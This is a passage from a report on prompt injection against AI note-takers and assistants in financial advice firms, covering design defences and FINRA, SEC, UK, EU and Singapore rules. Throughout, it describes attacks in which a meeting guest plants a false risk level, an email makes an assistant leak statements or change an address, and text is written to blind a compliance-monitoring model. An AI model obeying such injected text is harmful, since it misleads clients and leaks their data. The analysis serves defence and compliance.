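Tags don't solve this either, because Mrs Dunn's remark about losing sleep and Colin's claim that she accepts high risk come from the same transcript, so both carry the tag "meeting". With a separate tag for each speaker, software could identify Colin as the source of the claim but not check whether it was true. Garby and colleagues found the same limit when the file itself contained the fraudulent payment request. To stop the attack, the agent would have had to recognize the request as suspicious, which is the unreliable judgment these designs are meant to avoid.

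Meta says its rule isn't enough to protect against misinformation in an agent's response, which it counts among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection. That may be fair for a travel assistant that recommends a poor hotel, but in an advice firm a wrong sentence can lead to an unsuitable investment months later. The adviser takes the harmful action in good faith and with full authority, so there is no reason for a software policy to block it.

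The firm therefore still needs the checks on the text itself, such as links to the recording, the adviser's own list of the client's worries and a phone call for important changes. The design can make some of these checks easier by using a form that asks for a date, a number or a choice from a list where the note needs only a fact. This leaves an attacker less room than a paragraph would.

A stronger measure, based on map-reduce, is to have a separate copy of the reader summarise each speaker's words. Colin could then influence only the part under his own name. But this separates remarks from their context. Mrs Dunn's "Well, we'll see" means nothing without the claim she was answering, and a summary that left out her doubt would be worse than the original. The method also requires the software to know who is speaking.

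A less restrictive version would produce the full summary twice, once with the guest's lines and once without, and show the adviser where the two differ. "Client accepts high risk" should be missing from the summary made without Colin's lines, so the adviser could see that the claim came only from him. This design is untested. Models rarely word a summary the same way twice, so the software would have to ignore differences in phrasing, and if it used a model to do that, the model would read the same untrusted words.

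### What the adviser gives up

For the fixed job of writing up a meeting, the restrictions needn't take much time. Suppose an adviser holds ten meetings a week, and two of them lead to a five-minute phone call to confirm a change. If the separate approvals add two minutes to each meeting, the total is half an hour a week, compared with the eight hours that AMP's Nick Hilton said Copilot saved. The adviser also loses some convenience, because the assistant can't attach a document that a client asked for on the call, or write to an accountant whose address came up in conversation, until a person has found the document or entered the address.

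This is much less than the loss of half or more of the tasks in some CaMeL tests, mainly because one agent in those tests has to do many different jobs. As the adviser's requests become more open-ended, the share of tasks lost will get closer to those figures. For example, answering "What is outstanding on the Hale sale?" might require any of a hundred documents, and "sort it out" might require any tool the firm has.

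A firm could reasonably keep two assistants for this reason. The one that writes up meetings could change a few fields and send one kind of email, always with approval. The one that answers questions could read more widely but would return only plain text on the adviser's screen. To use an answer in an email to Hale, the adviser would have to copy it across themselves, and would probably read it while doing so.

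## What FINRA and US rules expect of the firm

In the US, a firm's duties come from general rules on supervision, records, advice and client data, most of which predate language models. The firm has to work out how these rules apply when an outsider has influenced what the assistant writes. No American regulator requires the restrictions placed on the note-taker in the redesigned version of Mrs Dunn's meeting.

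### Who supervises the adviser

Financial Planning's *FINRA puts AI under microscope in latest regulatory oversight report* describes FINRA as the self-regulatory organisation for the broker-dealer industry. A broker-dealer trades securities for clients or for itself. Nearly every broker-dealer that deals with the public has to join FINRA, which writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA.

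A firm that charges for investment advice is an investment adviser under US law, and FINRA doesn't supervise that business. Larger advisers register with the SEC and smaller ones generally with a state. Many big firms are both broker-dealers and investment advisers, so the same person may work under FINRA's rules for one of a client's accounts and the SEC's adviser rules for another.

A single product can fall under several supervisors. Bank of America has rolled out its meeting assistant at Merrill and at its Private Bank. Merrill is both a broker-dealer and an investment adviser. The Private Bank is part of a national bank, so it answers mainly to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

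### What FINRA has published

FINRA's December 2025 oversight report has a chapter on generative AI. FINRA intends its rules to be technologically neutral, so they apply to an AI note-taker as they do to any other tool. A firm can't defend itself by arguing that no rule mentions AI summaries, and there is no official checklist it can follow to prove it did enough.

The chapter's firmest statement is that Rule 3110 requires each member to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. It uses softer language for the rest, saying that firms "may want to consider" testing their tools and monitoring prompts and outputs. Monitoring may include storing logs of both, recording which model version was in use and having people check the results. For Mrs Dunn's meeting, a log would hold the transcript the model received and the summary it returned, so the firm could later discover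 that "Client accepts high risk" came from Colin. Recording the version is useful because a vendor's upgrade can make an assistant easier to attack.

This was the first of FINRA's annual reports to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). One risk is that an agent exceeds the user's actual or intended authority, as it would if it changed Mrs Dunn's address on Colin's word. Another is that people can't easily trace what an agent did over many steps. FINRA suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee an agent, and how to track and restrict its actions. The chapter doesn't mention prompt injection. In January 2026 FINRA was asking members for feedback on agents, and InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reported that there were no formal rule changes yet.

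FINRA has published an explanatory resource on prompt injection, which its *Guidance* list of publications dates 6 March 2026. The most practical part describes the risks by firm size. A small firm that relies on a vendor may find that the vendor's security differs from its own, and it faces further risk if the vendor's assistant can reach the firm's other systems. At a midsize firm, which typically uses AI in several business units, FINRA warns that an attack could expose client data, reveal proprietary strategies or compromise compliance monitoring. For large firms, FINRA stresses how much sensitive data an attacker could reach.

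If a firm monitors compliance by using a model to search its advisers' emails for misconduct, a dishonest adviser could write text meant to make the model report nothing. The resource recommends no particular controls and doesn't identify the rules that an attack might lead a firm to break.

### Binding rules and optional practices

FINRA (2025) says its full oversight report should not be read as requiring any practice beyond existing rules. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Effective Practices* (2026), a set of 12 principles published in August, carries a similar disclaimer.

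Lawyers' summaries sometimes make FINRA's guidance sound stricter than it is. Baker Donelson's *FINRA's GenAI Playbook* says FINRA "expects" the procedures of firms that use generative AI in their supervisory system to address the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. FINRA wrote that the procedures "may consider" these things. A careful firm would probably address them anyway, but a compliance officer should know which version a regulator could enforce.

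| Document | Status | Relevance to an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding on broker-dealers | Supervision of the advisers who use it |
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | Binding on broker-dealers | Records the firm must make and keep |
| Regulation Best Interest | Binding on broker-dealers | Recommendations based on its notes |
| Regulation S-P | Binding on broker-dealers and SEC-registered advisers | Protection of the client data it can reach |
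| FINRA's oversight report and effective practices | Optional | Testing, logs, vendor contracts |
| FINRA's prompt injection resource | Explanatory | Definitions and risks by size of firm |

### The false note about Mrs Dunn

Suppose Mrs Dunn's adviser works for a broker-dealer, and the false line that she accepts high risk has gone into her record. Under Rule 3110, a regulator would look at whether the firm had a reasonable system for catching such errors. A reasonable system can still miss one, so the false line isn't automatically a violation.

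A written instruction to check every summary would be weak evidence of such a system if nobody had looked at whether advisers followed it. A firm with 25 advisers who each hold nine meetings a week produces 225 notes a week. Comparing 2% of them with the recordings would mean checking four or five. The firm would have only a one-in-fifty chance of picking Mrs Dunn's note, but within a few months it would know whether its advisers correct their summaries or merely approve them. The law firm Baker Donelson warns that "The AI did it" won't be a defence, which follows from FINRA's position that the ordinary rules apply.

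Recordkeeping rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 specify which records broker-dealers must make, how long to keep them and in what format. They cover business-related communications, which clearly include the follow-up email to Mrs Dunn. It is less clear whether the firm must also keep the transcript, the prompt and the discarded first draft.

Most writing about AI notes specifically is lawyers' interpretation. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms Use of GenAI*, reasons that AI output may count as correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional one, depending on who receives it, and that each needs appropriate review and retention. Investment advisers have their own recordkeeping rule, and in InvestmentNews' *AI meeting notetakers spark hidden compliance risks for RIAs* (2026), compliance experts warn that note-takers quietly create business records and client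 communications.

If the firm has to keep the note as a record, nobody should delete the false line. It is safer to preserve the original and add a dated correction, so that a colleague who opens the file sees both. Keeping the recording too would help prove what Mrs Dunn said, but it would add to the private material an attacker could steal, and FINRA's effective practices include limiting retention to what business and regulation require.

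FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-10* (2024) reminds members not to record FINRA's own calls and meetings, and warns that AI tools "might produce inaccurate transcripts", so a transcript isn't conclusive evidence.

Rule 17a-3 also contains an older safeguard that could defeat Colin's change of address. When a broker-dealer updates a client's address in the account record, it generally has to send a notice to the old address within 30 days, so Mrs Dunn would get a letter about a move she hadn't made. The firm should check that an agent's change triggers the letter just as a staff member's does, particularly if the agent works in the client record system and the official account record is kept elsewhere.

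The email that thanks Mrs Dunn and confirms her new risk level also raises a problem under FINRA's Rule 2210, which forbids false or misleading statements in communications with the public, including letters and emails to a single client. Leila Shaver, founder of My RIA Lawyer, told an industry conference that the SEC has said a human needs to review anything a firm creates with AI. Her account of the SEC's position is stricter than FINRA's chapter, which mentions human review only as something that monitoring "may include". A firm whose note-taker emails clients automatically has no such review.

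The most expensive consequence would come later, if a colleague recommended a risky fund. Regulation Best Interest requires a broker-dealer to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation to a retail client is in the client's best interest, given a profile that includes the client's risk tolerance. An investment adviser's fiduciary duty requires much the same, and both standards apply regardless of who wrote the profile.

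The colleague could truthfully say that the file supported the fund. The firm would have a harder time saying so, because its own adviser had heard Mrs Dunn say she would lose sleep over a fall in her savings. A sudden change to "high" in a 78-year-old's record should also have prompted someone to ask why.

### When client data leaves the firm

Regulation S-P is the SEC's rule on protecting client information. Larger firms had to comply with its 2024 amendments by 3 December 2025 and smaller ones by 3 June 2026, according to FINRA's *Cybersecurity and Cyber-Enabled Fraud*. Mondaq's *New SEC Cybersecurity Rules Begin to Take Effect* reports that trade associations asked for more time and the SEC refused. Russ and Connors (2026) told smaller firms in *Regulation S-P Amendments* that the SEC has indicated compliance will be a priority in its examinations later in 2026.

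eCFR's *Procedures to safeguard customer information* requires firms to have written policies designed to protect against unauthorised "access to or use of" customer information that could cause substantial harm or inconvenience. This wording fits prompt injection because it covers use as well as access. An assistant that leaks Peter Hale's bank statements had permission to open them, but nobody authorised it to use them for a stranger. A rule that covered only the assistant's access might not have covered the attack.

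The policies must also protect against anticipated threats to the "security or integrity" of the information. Integrity would seem to cover a false risk level, even if no data leaves the firm. FINRA described prompt injection to its members in March 2026, so a broker-dealer would now struggle to argue that it couldn't have anticipated the threat, even though FINRA's document is optional and creates no duty of its own. These are interpretations of the text, and no court or regulator appears to have tested them in a prompt injection case.

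The amendments also require a firm to notify each person whose sensitive information an outsider has accessed or used without authorisation, or is reasonably likely to have, unless a reasonable investigation finds that substantial harm or inconvenience is unlikely. The firm must send the notice within 30 days of becoming aware that an incident has occurred or is reasonably likely to have occurred. These requirements seem to lead to quite different results across this report's examples.

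| Event | Likely result under Regulation S-P |
|---|---|
| Colin's remark puts a false risk level in the note | No notice on that ground alone, because nobody has obtained Mrs Dunn's data |
| Her statements go to an address she never approved | An investigation, then a notice to her unless the firm finds that harm is unlikely |
| An email makes the assistant send Hale's account details to a stranger | The same for Hale |
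| The assistant leaks client files and the firm can't tell whose | Notice to everyone with sensitive information in the system, except those the firm can reasonably rule out |

The last row gives firms a strong practical reason to keep logs. Suppose an assistant can search the files of 4,000 clients, and an attacker gets it to leak three of them. If the firm has a record of which files the assistant retrieved, it can write to just those three clients, rather than possibly having to write to all 4,000. FINRA's chapter treats prompt and output logs as optional. In its effective practices, though, FINRA points out that a broker-dealer relying on security logs to comply with Regulation S-P must keep them for at least three years.

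The 30 days start only when the firm learns that a leak happened or was reasonably likely, and an attack through an assistant can leave few signs, as EchoLeak did. A firm that reads about such a flaw in the news learns only that a leak was possible, not that one was reasonably likely. It would be sensible for the firm to search its logs at that point and record its conclusion, since the rule lets it skip the notice only after a reasonable investigation.

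### Responsibility for vendors

A firm keeps these duties when it buys an assistant from an outside provider. FINRA expects members to have written supervisory procedures for work they outsource. Under Regulation S-P, a firm must oversee its service providers through due diligence and monitoring. The firm's procedures must be designed to ensure that a provider reports a breach as soon as possible, and within 72 hours of learning that someone has gained unauthorised access to a customer information system the provider maintains. A firm can agree in writing that the provider will notify clients, but the obligation to ensure that clients are notified "rests with the covered institution", meaning the firm.

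Two limits in the wording matter for AI products. The 72-hour deadline runs from a breach, so a vendor that learns of a flaw from researchers, as Microsoft did with the ReLeak flaws, doesn't seem to owe its customers a report while it prepares a fix. A service provider is someone who handles client information by providing services "directly" to the firm. This covers a note-taker's vendor, but may not cover the company whose language model the vendor uses. FINRA goes further in its optional practices, recommending that firms learn who their vendors' vendors are.

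A breach at Klue, which sells software for tracking business competitors, shows how an attack on one vendor can expose its customers' other systems. According to FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*, Klue detected on 12 June 2026 that attackers had entered its systems with a stolen service-account credential. Klue described it as a legacy credential for an integration service, according to Risky Bulletin's *Klue breach impacts security firms*. The attackers then took OAuth tokens, which let one program access another without the user's password. Klue's customers had issued these tokens to connect Klue to products such as Salesforce, SharePoint, Zoom and Slack.

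The attackers used the tokens to enter customers' Salesforce systems and copy client records in bulk with automated scripts. More than a dozen organisations, including several security companies, confirmed that the breach had affected them.

Neither FINRA nor Risky Bulletin describes this attack as prompt injection, and the attackers did not need to fool a model. The same is true of an earlier breach involving the Drift chatbot. FINRA's *Salesloft Drift AI Supply Chain Attack* reports that attackers stole tokens through Drift's integration and affected more than 700 organisations in August 2025. A filter for injected instructions, or a design like CaMeL, would not have stopped either attack.

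Both the breaches and prompt injection exploit the connection between an outside tool and the firm's systems. A note-taker that updates Salesforce or reads a mailbox needs a token or similar credential, and whoever controls the note-taker's side of the connection gets the access the token allows. Limiting a token to a few fields, or to one client at a time, reduces the damage whether the attacker has stolen the token or misled the model that uses it. A firm should also be able to cancel the token quickly. FINRA told firms with Klue integrations to revoke and replace their tokens immediately and to search their Salesforce logs for unusual bulk requests.

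FINRA sent its alert on 26 June, two weeks after Klue found the breach, so a firm that waited for it would have lost time. The 72-hour rule might not have helped much, because the attackers took the client records from systems that Salesforce maintained, while Klue was the company that knew about the stolen tokens. To avoid disputes over who should have reported what, a contract could require the vendor to tell the firm about any theft of credentials that give access to the firm's systems, wherever the data is held.

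FINRA also suggests contract terms that let the firm audit the vendor and that set out how data is handled when the contract ends. For AI products, it recommends asking how the vendor uses generative AI and adjusting default settings to suit the firm's needs and obligations. A small advice firm can't realistically audit Microsoft or rewrite its contract, but it can change settings, such as turning off automatic emails to clients, in a few minutes and without the vendor's consent.

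### Bank guidance that leaves out generative AI

Since 2011, US banks had managed model risk under joint guidance from the OCC and the Federal Reserve, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with a document that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13.

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". Its definition of a model would leave out many assistants anyway, because it describes a quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates. Software that predicts loan defaults fits that definition much better than software that summarises a conversation.

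The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, and the OCC states that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for not following it. However, KPMG's *Model Risk Management* notes that supervisors can still criticise poor risk management when they link it to unsafe practices or violations of law. So a bank whose assistant leaks client files couldn't defend itself by pointing out that the guidance omits assistants. Banks also have their own federal standards for protecting customer information.

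The agencies said they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers have to work out how to handle agents for themselves. A bank could borrow practices from the guidance, such as validating a vendor's product before relying on it, but would have to design the tests itself. Banks can validate an estimate of loan losses by comparing it with what borrowers later did, but to validate a note-taker, a bank would need to plant instructions and false claims in trial meetings and check what ended up in the file.

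### No known enforcement action

Neither FINRA nor the SEC appears to have publicly punished a firm over prompt injection by late November 2026. FINRA's security alerts that year covered more familiar threats, including phishing, stolen credentials and badly configured customer portals. An alert of 23 November did involve AI, but it warned of attackers using an open-source AI framework against financial and technology firms, not of attacks on the firms' own AI.

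The lack of cases may mean that attacks on firms' assistants are still rare, or that firms don't recognise them. A firm that keeps only the finished note can't tell an injected line from a hallucination or an adviser's mistake.

A regulator wouldn't need to use the term "prompt injection" either. If a client like Mrs Dunn complained, FINRA could bring the case as a failure of supervision or an unsuitable recommendation, and the published decision might mention the note-taker only briefly.

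## How the United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore approach the same risk

The United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore all hold a financial firm responsible when an outsider manipulates its AI assistant, even if another company built the product. The UK relies on general duties and on the accountability of individual managers. The EU has a detailed law on technology failures, and Singapore has written guidelines specifically for AI. Among these rules, prompt injection is known to appear by name only in the draft of Singapore's guidelines.

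### Britain: existing rules and a named manager

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. On its page about AI, the FCA points firms to rules they already follow, chiefly the Consumer Duty and the rules on senior managers' accountability. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that British regulators propose no AI-specific rules for financial services, because they think existing rules can deal with AI. These rules therefore apply to prompt injection only through general duties.

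The Consumer Duty requires a firm to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers and to communicate in a way that meets their information needs. The email confirming a risk level that Mrs Dunn never chose would be hard to reconcile with either requirement. The National Cyber Security Centre's warning about prompt injection makes such harm easier to foresee.

The UK's rules on senior managers make individuals personally accountable for this risk. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can act against that manager for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. This gives the manager a strong reason to ask, before the firm buys an AI note-taker, what it can access and who checks its notes.

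It is less clear what counts as a reasonable step when nobody at the firm can inspect the model. The manager who bought the note-taker and the one who supervises the advisers might also each think the other is responsible for its mistakes. In January 2026, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported that legal experts wanted the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failings.

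Firms disagree about how much clarification they want. TheCityUK, which represents the British financial industry, told the FCA that its members need to know how the rules apply when firms depend on long supply chains and unregulated technology companies. Some members favoured non-binding worked examples, while others feared that these would become rules in practice. An example about a client meeting would help a small advice firm, but examiners might then expect every firm to copy it.

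The FCA also offers AI Live Testing, set up in 2025, in which selected firms work with the regulator on AI systems that are ready, or nearly ready, for use with real customers. A firm could use it to find out what its note-taker does when someone in a trial meeting gives it instructions. But it is voluntary and places are limited, so most advisers will use assistants that the FCA has never seen tested.

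### What the FCA has said about agents

In January 2026 the FCA launched the Mills Review of AI in retail financial services, and published the results that summer. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), research for the FCA suggested that around a fifth of British adults may be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they set. The review recommended considering whether the regulatory perimeter, the line between businesses the FCA regulates and those it doesn't, is still in the right place as these agents develop.

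The vendor of a note-taking tool is usually outside the FCA's regulatory perimeter, so if the tool leaks Peter Hale's bank statements, the FCA can take action against the advice firm much more easily than against the vendor.

A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says that the FCA will review the regulatory perimeter within three to six months, and that the senior managers' rules and the Consumer Duty will stay as they are. A&O Shearman expected the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. An adviser's firm is already inside the perimeter, so those examples could matter more to it than a change in the perimeter would.

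In May 2026, the FCA issued a separate statement on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the statement introduced no new rules, but the FCA expected firms to have appropriate systems and controls. The FCA also warned that malicious use of frontier AI amplifies threats to firms and their customers. This differs from prompt injection, in which an outsider turns the firm's own assistant against it, but the two can overlap, as when researchers used AI agents to write and test the ReLeak attacks on Copilot.

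### The European Union: a law about technology failures

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial businesses, but excludes some small advice firms that are exempt from the EU's main investment law. DORA deals with information and communication technology in general. It doesn't mention prompt injection, and it was written before most firms had AI assistants.

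Before an incident, a firm has to identify its technology risks, protect its systems and be able to detect unusual activity. It must also keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. Unless it is very small, it must test the systems behind its "critical or important functions" at least once a year. Larger firms that authorities select must also have specialists imitate real attackers on their live systems at least every three years.

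Whether a note-taker supports a critical or important function therefore has significant consequences for a firm. It may do so even if advisers could type their own notes during a day-long outage, because DORA's definition also covers a function whose defective performance would seriously impair the firm's compliance with the conditions of its authorisation. A note-taker that works every day but sometimes records the wrong risk level could meet that test if the firm bases its advice on the notes. A firm that considers only outages will probably rate its assistant too low.

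DORA also requires certain terms in supplier contracts. The supplier must help with any incident connected to its service, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a way to leave. A small firm is unlikely to negotiate such terms with Microsoft alone, so it helps that the law requires them in the contracts of every customer in the same position. The firm remains fully responsible for its own compliance.

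The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand manipulated inputs. In finance, its list of high-risk uses covers assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, so an AI note-taker for client meetings would normally not count as high-risk.

### When a prompt injection is a reportable incident

Under DORA, a firm must record every technology incident but report only major ones to its supervisor. An incident is an unplanned event that compromises the security of the firm's systems and harms either its services or the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data. If an email makes the assistant send Hale's statements to a stranger, that is almost certainly an incident, because the statements are no longer confidential.

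To decide whether it is major, the firm applies a test in a supplementary EU regulation of 2024. The incident must have affected critical services, which include any financial service that needs authorisation. Investment advice needs it, so a leak from an assistant that advisers use for their work would probably qualify. One of two further conditions must also hold:

- somebody gained successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the firm's systems, and data losses may result
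- the incident crossed at least two of six thresholds, which concern the clients and transactions affected, reputation, duration, geographical spread, data losses and cost.

The condition on access has no minimum number of clients, so if it covers prompt injection, a firm must report the theft of even a single client's statements. But a firm could argue that nobody gained access in Hale's case, because the stranger who wrote to Hale's adviser never logged in and the assistant opened only files it had permission to open. A supervisor could reply that the stranger gained access by controlling the assistant and receiving the files. The wording doesn't settle which of them is right. The remote-control attacks on ZoomMate and Copilot Cowork would be easier to classify as access, because the attacker was running commands.

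If the leak didn't count as access, the firm would turn to the thresholds. Suppose all of its 4,000 clients use the affected service, and the assistant leaked three clients' statements. That is far below the client threshold of more than 10%, which here means more than 400 people. The cost would have to exceed €100,000. But an incident crosses the duration threshold if it lasts longer than 24 hours, and the data loss threshold if the damage to the data impairs the firm's ability to meet its regulatory duties. A leak that continued from Friday to Monday could therefore be major even if it affected only three clients.

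| Event | Likely result under DORA |
|---|---|
| The firm's filter blocks an email containing an injection | No incident. The firm may report a significant threat voluntarily |
| Colin says that his aunt accepts high risk, and the note records it as her decision | Probably a failure of supervision, since nobody compromised a system |
| An email makes the assistant leak three clients' statements | An incident, and a major one if it counts as access or crosses two thresholds |
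| A malicious skill gives an attacker remote control and access to client files | Very probably a major incident |

Except at very small firms, small incidents with the same apparent cause that happen at least twice in six months count as one major incident if together they pass the test. Leaks caused by the same email in several advisers' mailboxes might qualify, provided the firm notices that they are related.

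A firm must send its supervisor a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report, which must cover the root cause, is due within a month of the intermediate one. A firm that kept no record of what its assistant read would find the root cause hard to explain, and if the assistant is a vendor's product, it may have to ask the vendor.

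### Singapore: final guidelines for AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, opened a consultation on guidelines for AI risk management on 13 November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. MAS guidelines aren't law, and departing from them is not an offence, but MAS can consider a departure when it judges how well a firm manages its risks.

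Techgoondu (2025) reported that the consultation paper listed prompt injection among the risks, and Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* also attributes the warning to MAS. Press accounts of the final guidelines don't name prompt injection, but they mention testing, cybersecurity and human oversight, which would cover it. A firm that doesn't test its systems with planted instructions would be omitting a risk that MAS identified a year earlier.

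The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* says that from 7 October 2027, firms should meet the expectations on oversight and on identifying and rating their uses of AI. By 7 October 2028, they should also meet those on controls throughout a system's life and on having the necessary skills and technology. An assistant could therefore be in a firm's inventory for a year before full testing is expected.

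MAS asks for less where a mistake would do little harm. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that basic policies are enough if poor performance is unlikely to have a material adverse effect on the firm, its customers or others, as when a tool summarises internal meeting notes. A note-taker for client meetings carries more risk, even though the software may be identical, because a false line in Mrs Dunn's note could lead to an unsuitable investment. It also can't follow a basic policy such as restricting the input of client information, because client meetings are what it takes notes on.

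### What firms objected to

ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with about 150 members in Asia's financial industry, supported the aims of the draft but found its scope too broad. It said a full register of every AI use, model and supplier feature could be an immense operational burden. It also asked whether several agents running on one system would each need their own entry. MAS still expects an inventory, although firms can now adjust their controls to the risk.

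On other points the final version is closer to what the industry wanted. ASIFMA objected to a compulsory new committee for AI risk, and MAS now says existing structures are enough if they provide adequate oversight. ASIFMA also suggested a longer or phased timetable, and MAS replaced the proposed single year with two phases.

The objection most relevant to prompt injection concerned suppliers. Most of ASIFMA's members wanted the guidelines to cover AI that a firm buys, but not AI that a supplier uses to deliver some other service. This was reasonable, because a firm can't test a model it can't see. ASIFMA also reported that suppliers often change their AI products without notice. It proposed limiting one set of expectations, including those on such changes, to services that are marketed as AI tools for advisory or customer-facing use or that have a high impact. A summary feature added without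 notice to ordinary meeting software might then go unchecked, even though it processes the same client conversations as a product sold for that purpose.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore holds firms accountable for AI in the services they deliver, whoever developed or operates it. If a firm can't reduce the risk of a supplier's AI to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

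ASIFMA also asked what the draft meant by "kill switches" and when MAS would accept a milder measure, such as turning off one function. ZoomMate's stop button was ineffective, so a firm should test that its switch ends an agent's access to client files as well as the conversation on the screen.

### Singapore's checkpoint for agents

MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what more it should say about agents. In July 2026 it published a proposal, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), developed with financial and technology companies. SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The agent has to declare the action, and the checkpoint checks that the agent has authority and assesses the action before letting it proceed. The system keeps records so that people can review what happened and put it right.

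Like CaMeL's policies, the checkpoint could block a change to Mrs Dunn's address until someone had confirmed it with her, but it would do little about a false sentence in her file note.

A firm can treat SAFR as a design to discuss with vendors, but it is not guidance, and Baker McKenzie notes that it doesn't anticipate future guidance either. MAS has been blunter about customers' own agents. In November 2026 its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised people not to give personal agents the logins to their financial accounts, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. He also announced work on a "Know Your Agent" protocol, which would let a bank identify who an agent is acting for and what it may do. Such a protocol could establish that an agent belongs to Hale, but the agent could still be following instructions a stranger wrote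 in a payment reference.

### The same leak in London, Dublin and Singapore

Suppose an advice firm large enough for all these rules to apply has offices in the three cities. On a Friday, an email makes its assistant leak the statements of Hale and two other clients, and the firm finds out on Monday. The table assumes that Singapore's new guidelines are fully in effect.

| Stage | United Kingdom | European Union | Singapore |
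|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A senior manager takes reasonable steps to control the assistant | The firm assesses the risk, tests important systems and agrees the required contract terms | The firm lists the assistant, rates its risk, and tests and monitors it |
| During | The firm tells the FCA at once about serious matters, including some that could cause a customer serious detriment | The firm contains the leak, classifies it and reports it if it is major | Staff report it internally. MAS hears within an hour of discovery if it severely disrupts the firm or materially affects customer service |
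| After | The firm puts right foreseeable harm that it caused, with compensation where appropriate | The firm reports the root cause of a major incident and tells clients if it affects their financial interests | The firm sends MAS a root-cause report within 14 days if it had to notify, and reconsiders the supplier if the risk is too high |

Singapore's one-hour reporting deadline comes from its older technology rules, and a leak affecting three people might not be serious enough to trigger it. In Britain, the FCA has been working on more specific incident reporting rules since a consultation in December 2024.

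For such a small leak, the clearest duty may come from data protection law. Britain and the EU both require a firm to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The duty applies however few people are affected, and it also covers security breaches that lead to the unauthorised alteration of personal data. If someone had used an injected command to change Mrs Dunn's address, the firm might have had to report it even if no file had left the firm.

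Colin's remark about the customer's attitude to risk would probably not trigger any of these reports, because no one broke a security control and no data was lost or leaked. Britain's approach suits this case best because the Consumer Duty focuses on customer outcomes. It applies whether she was harmed by an attack, a misunderstanding or an adviser who approved the note without reading it.
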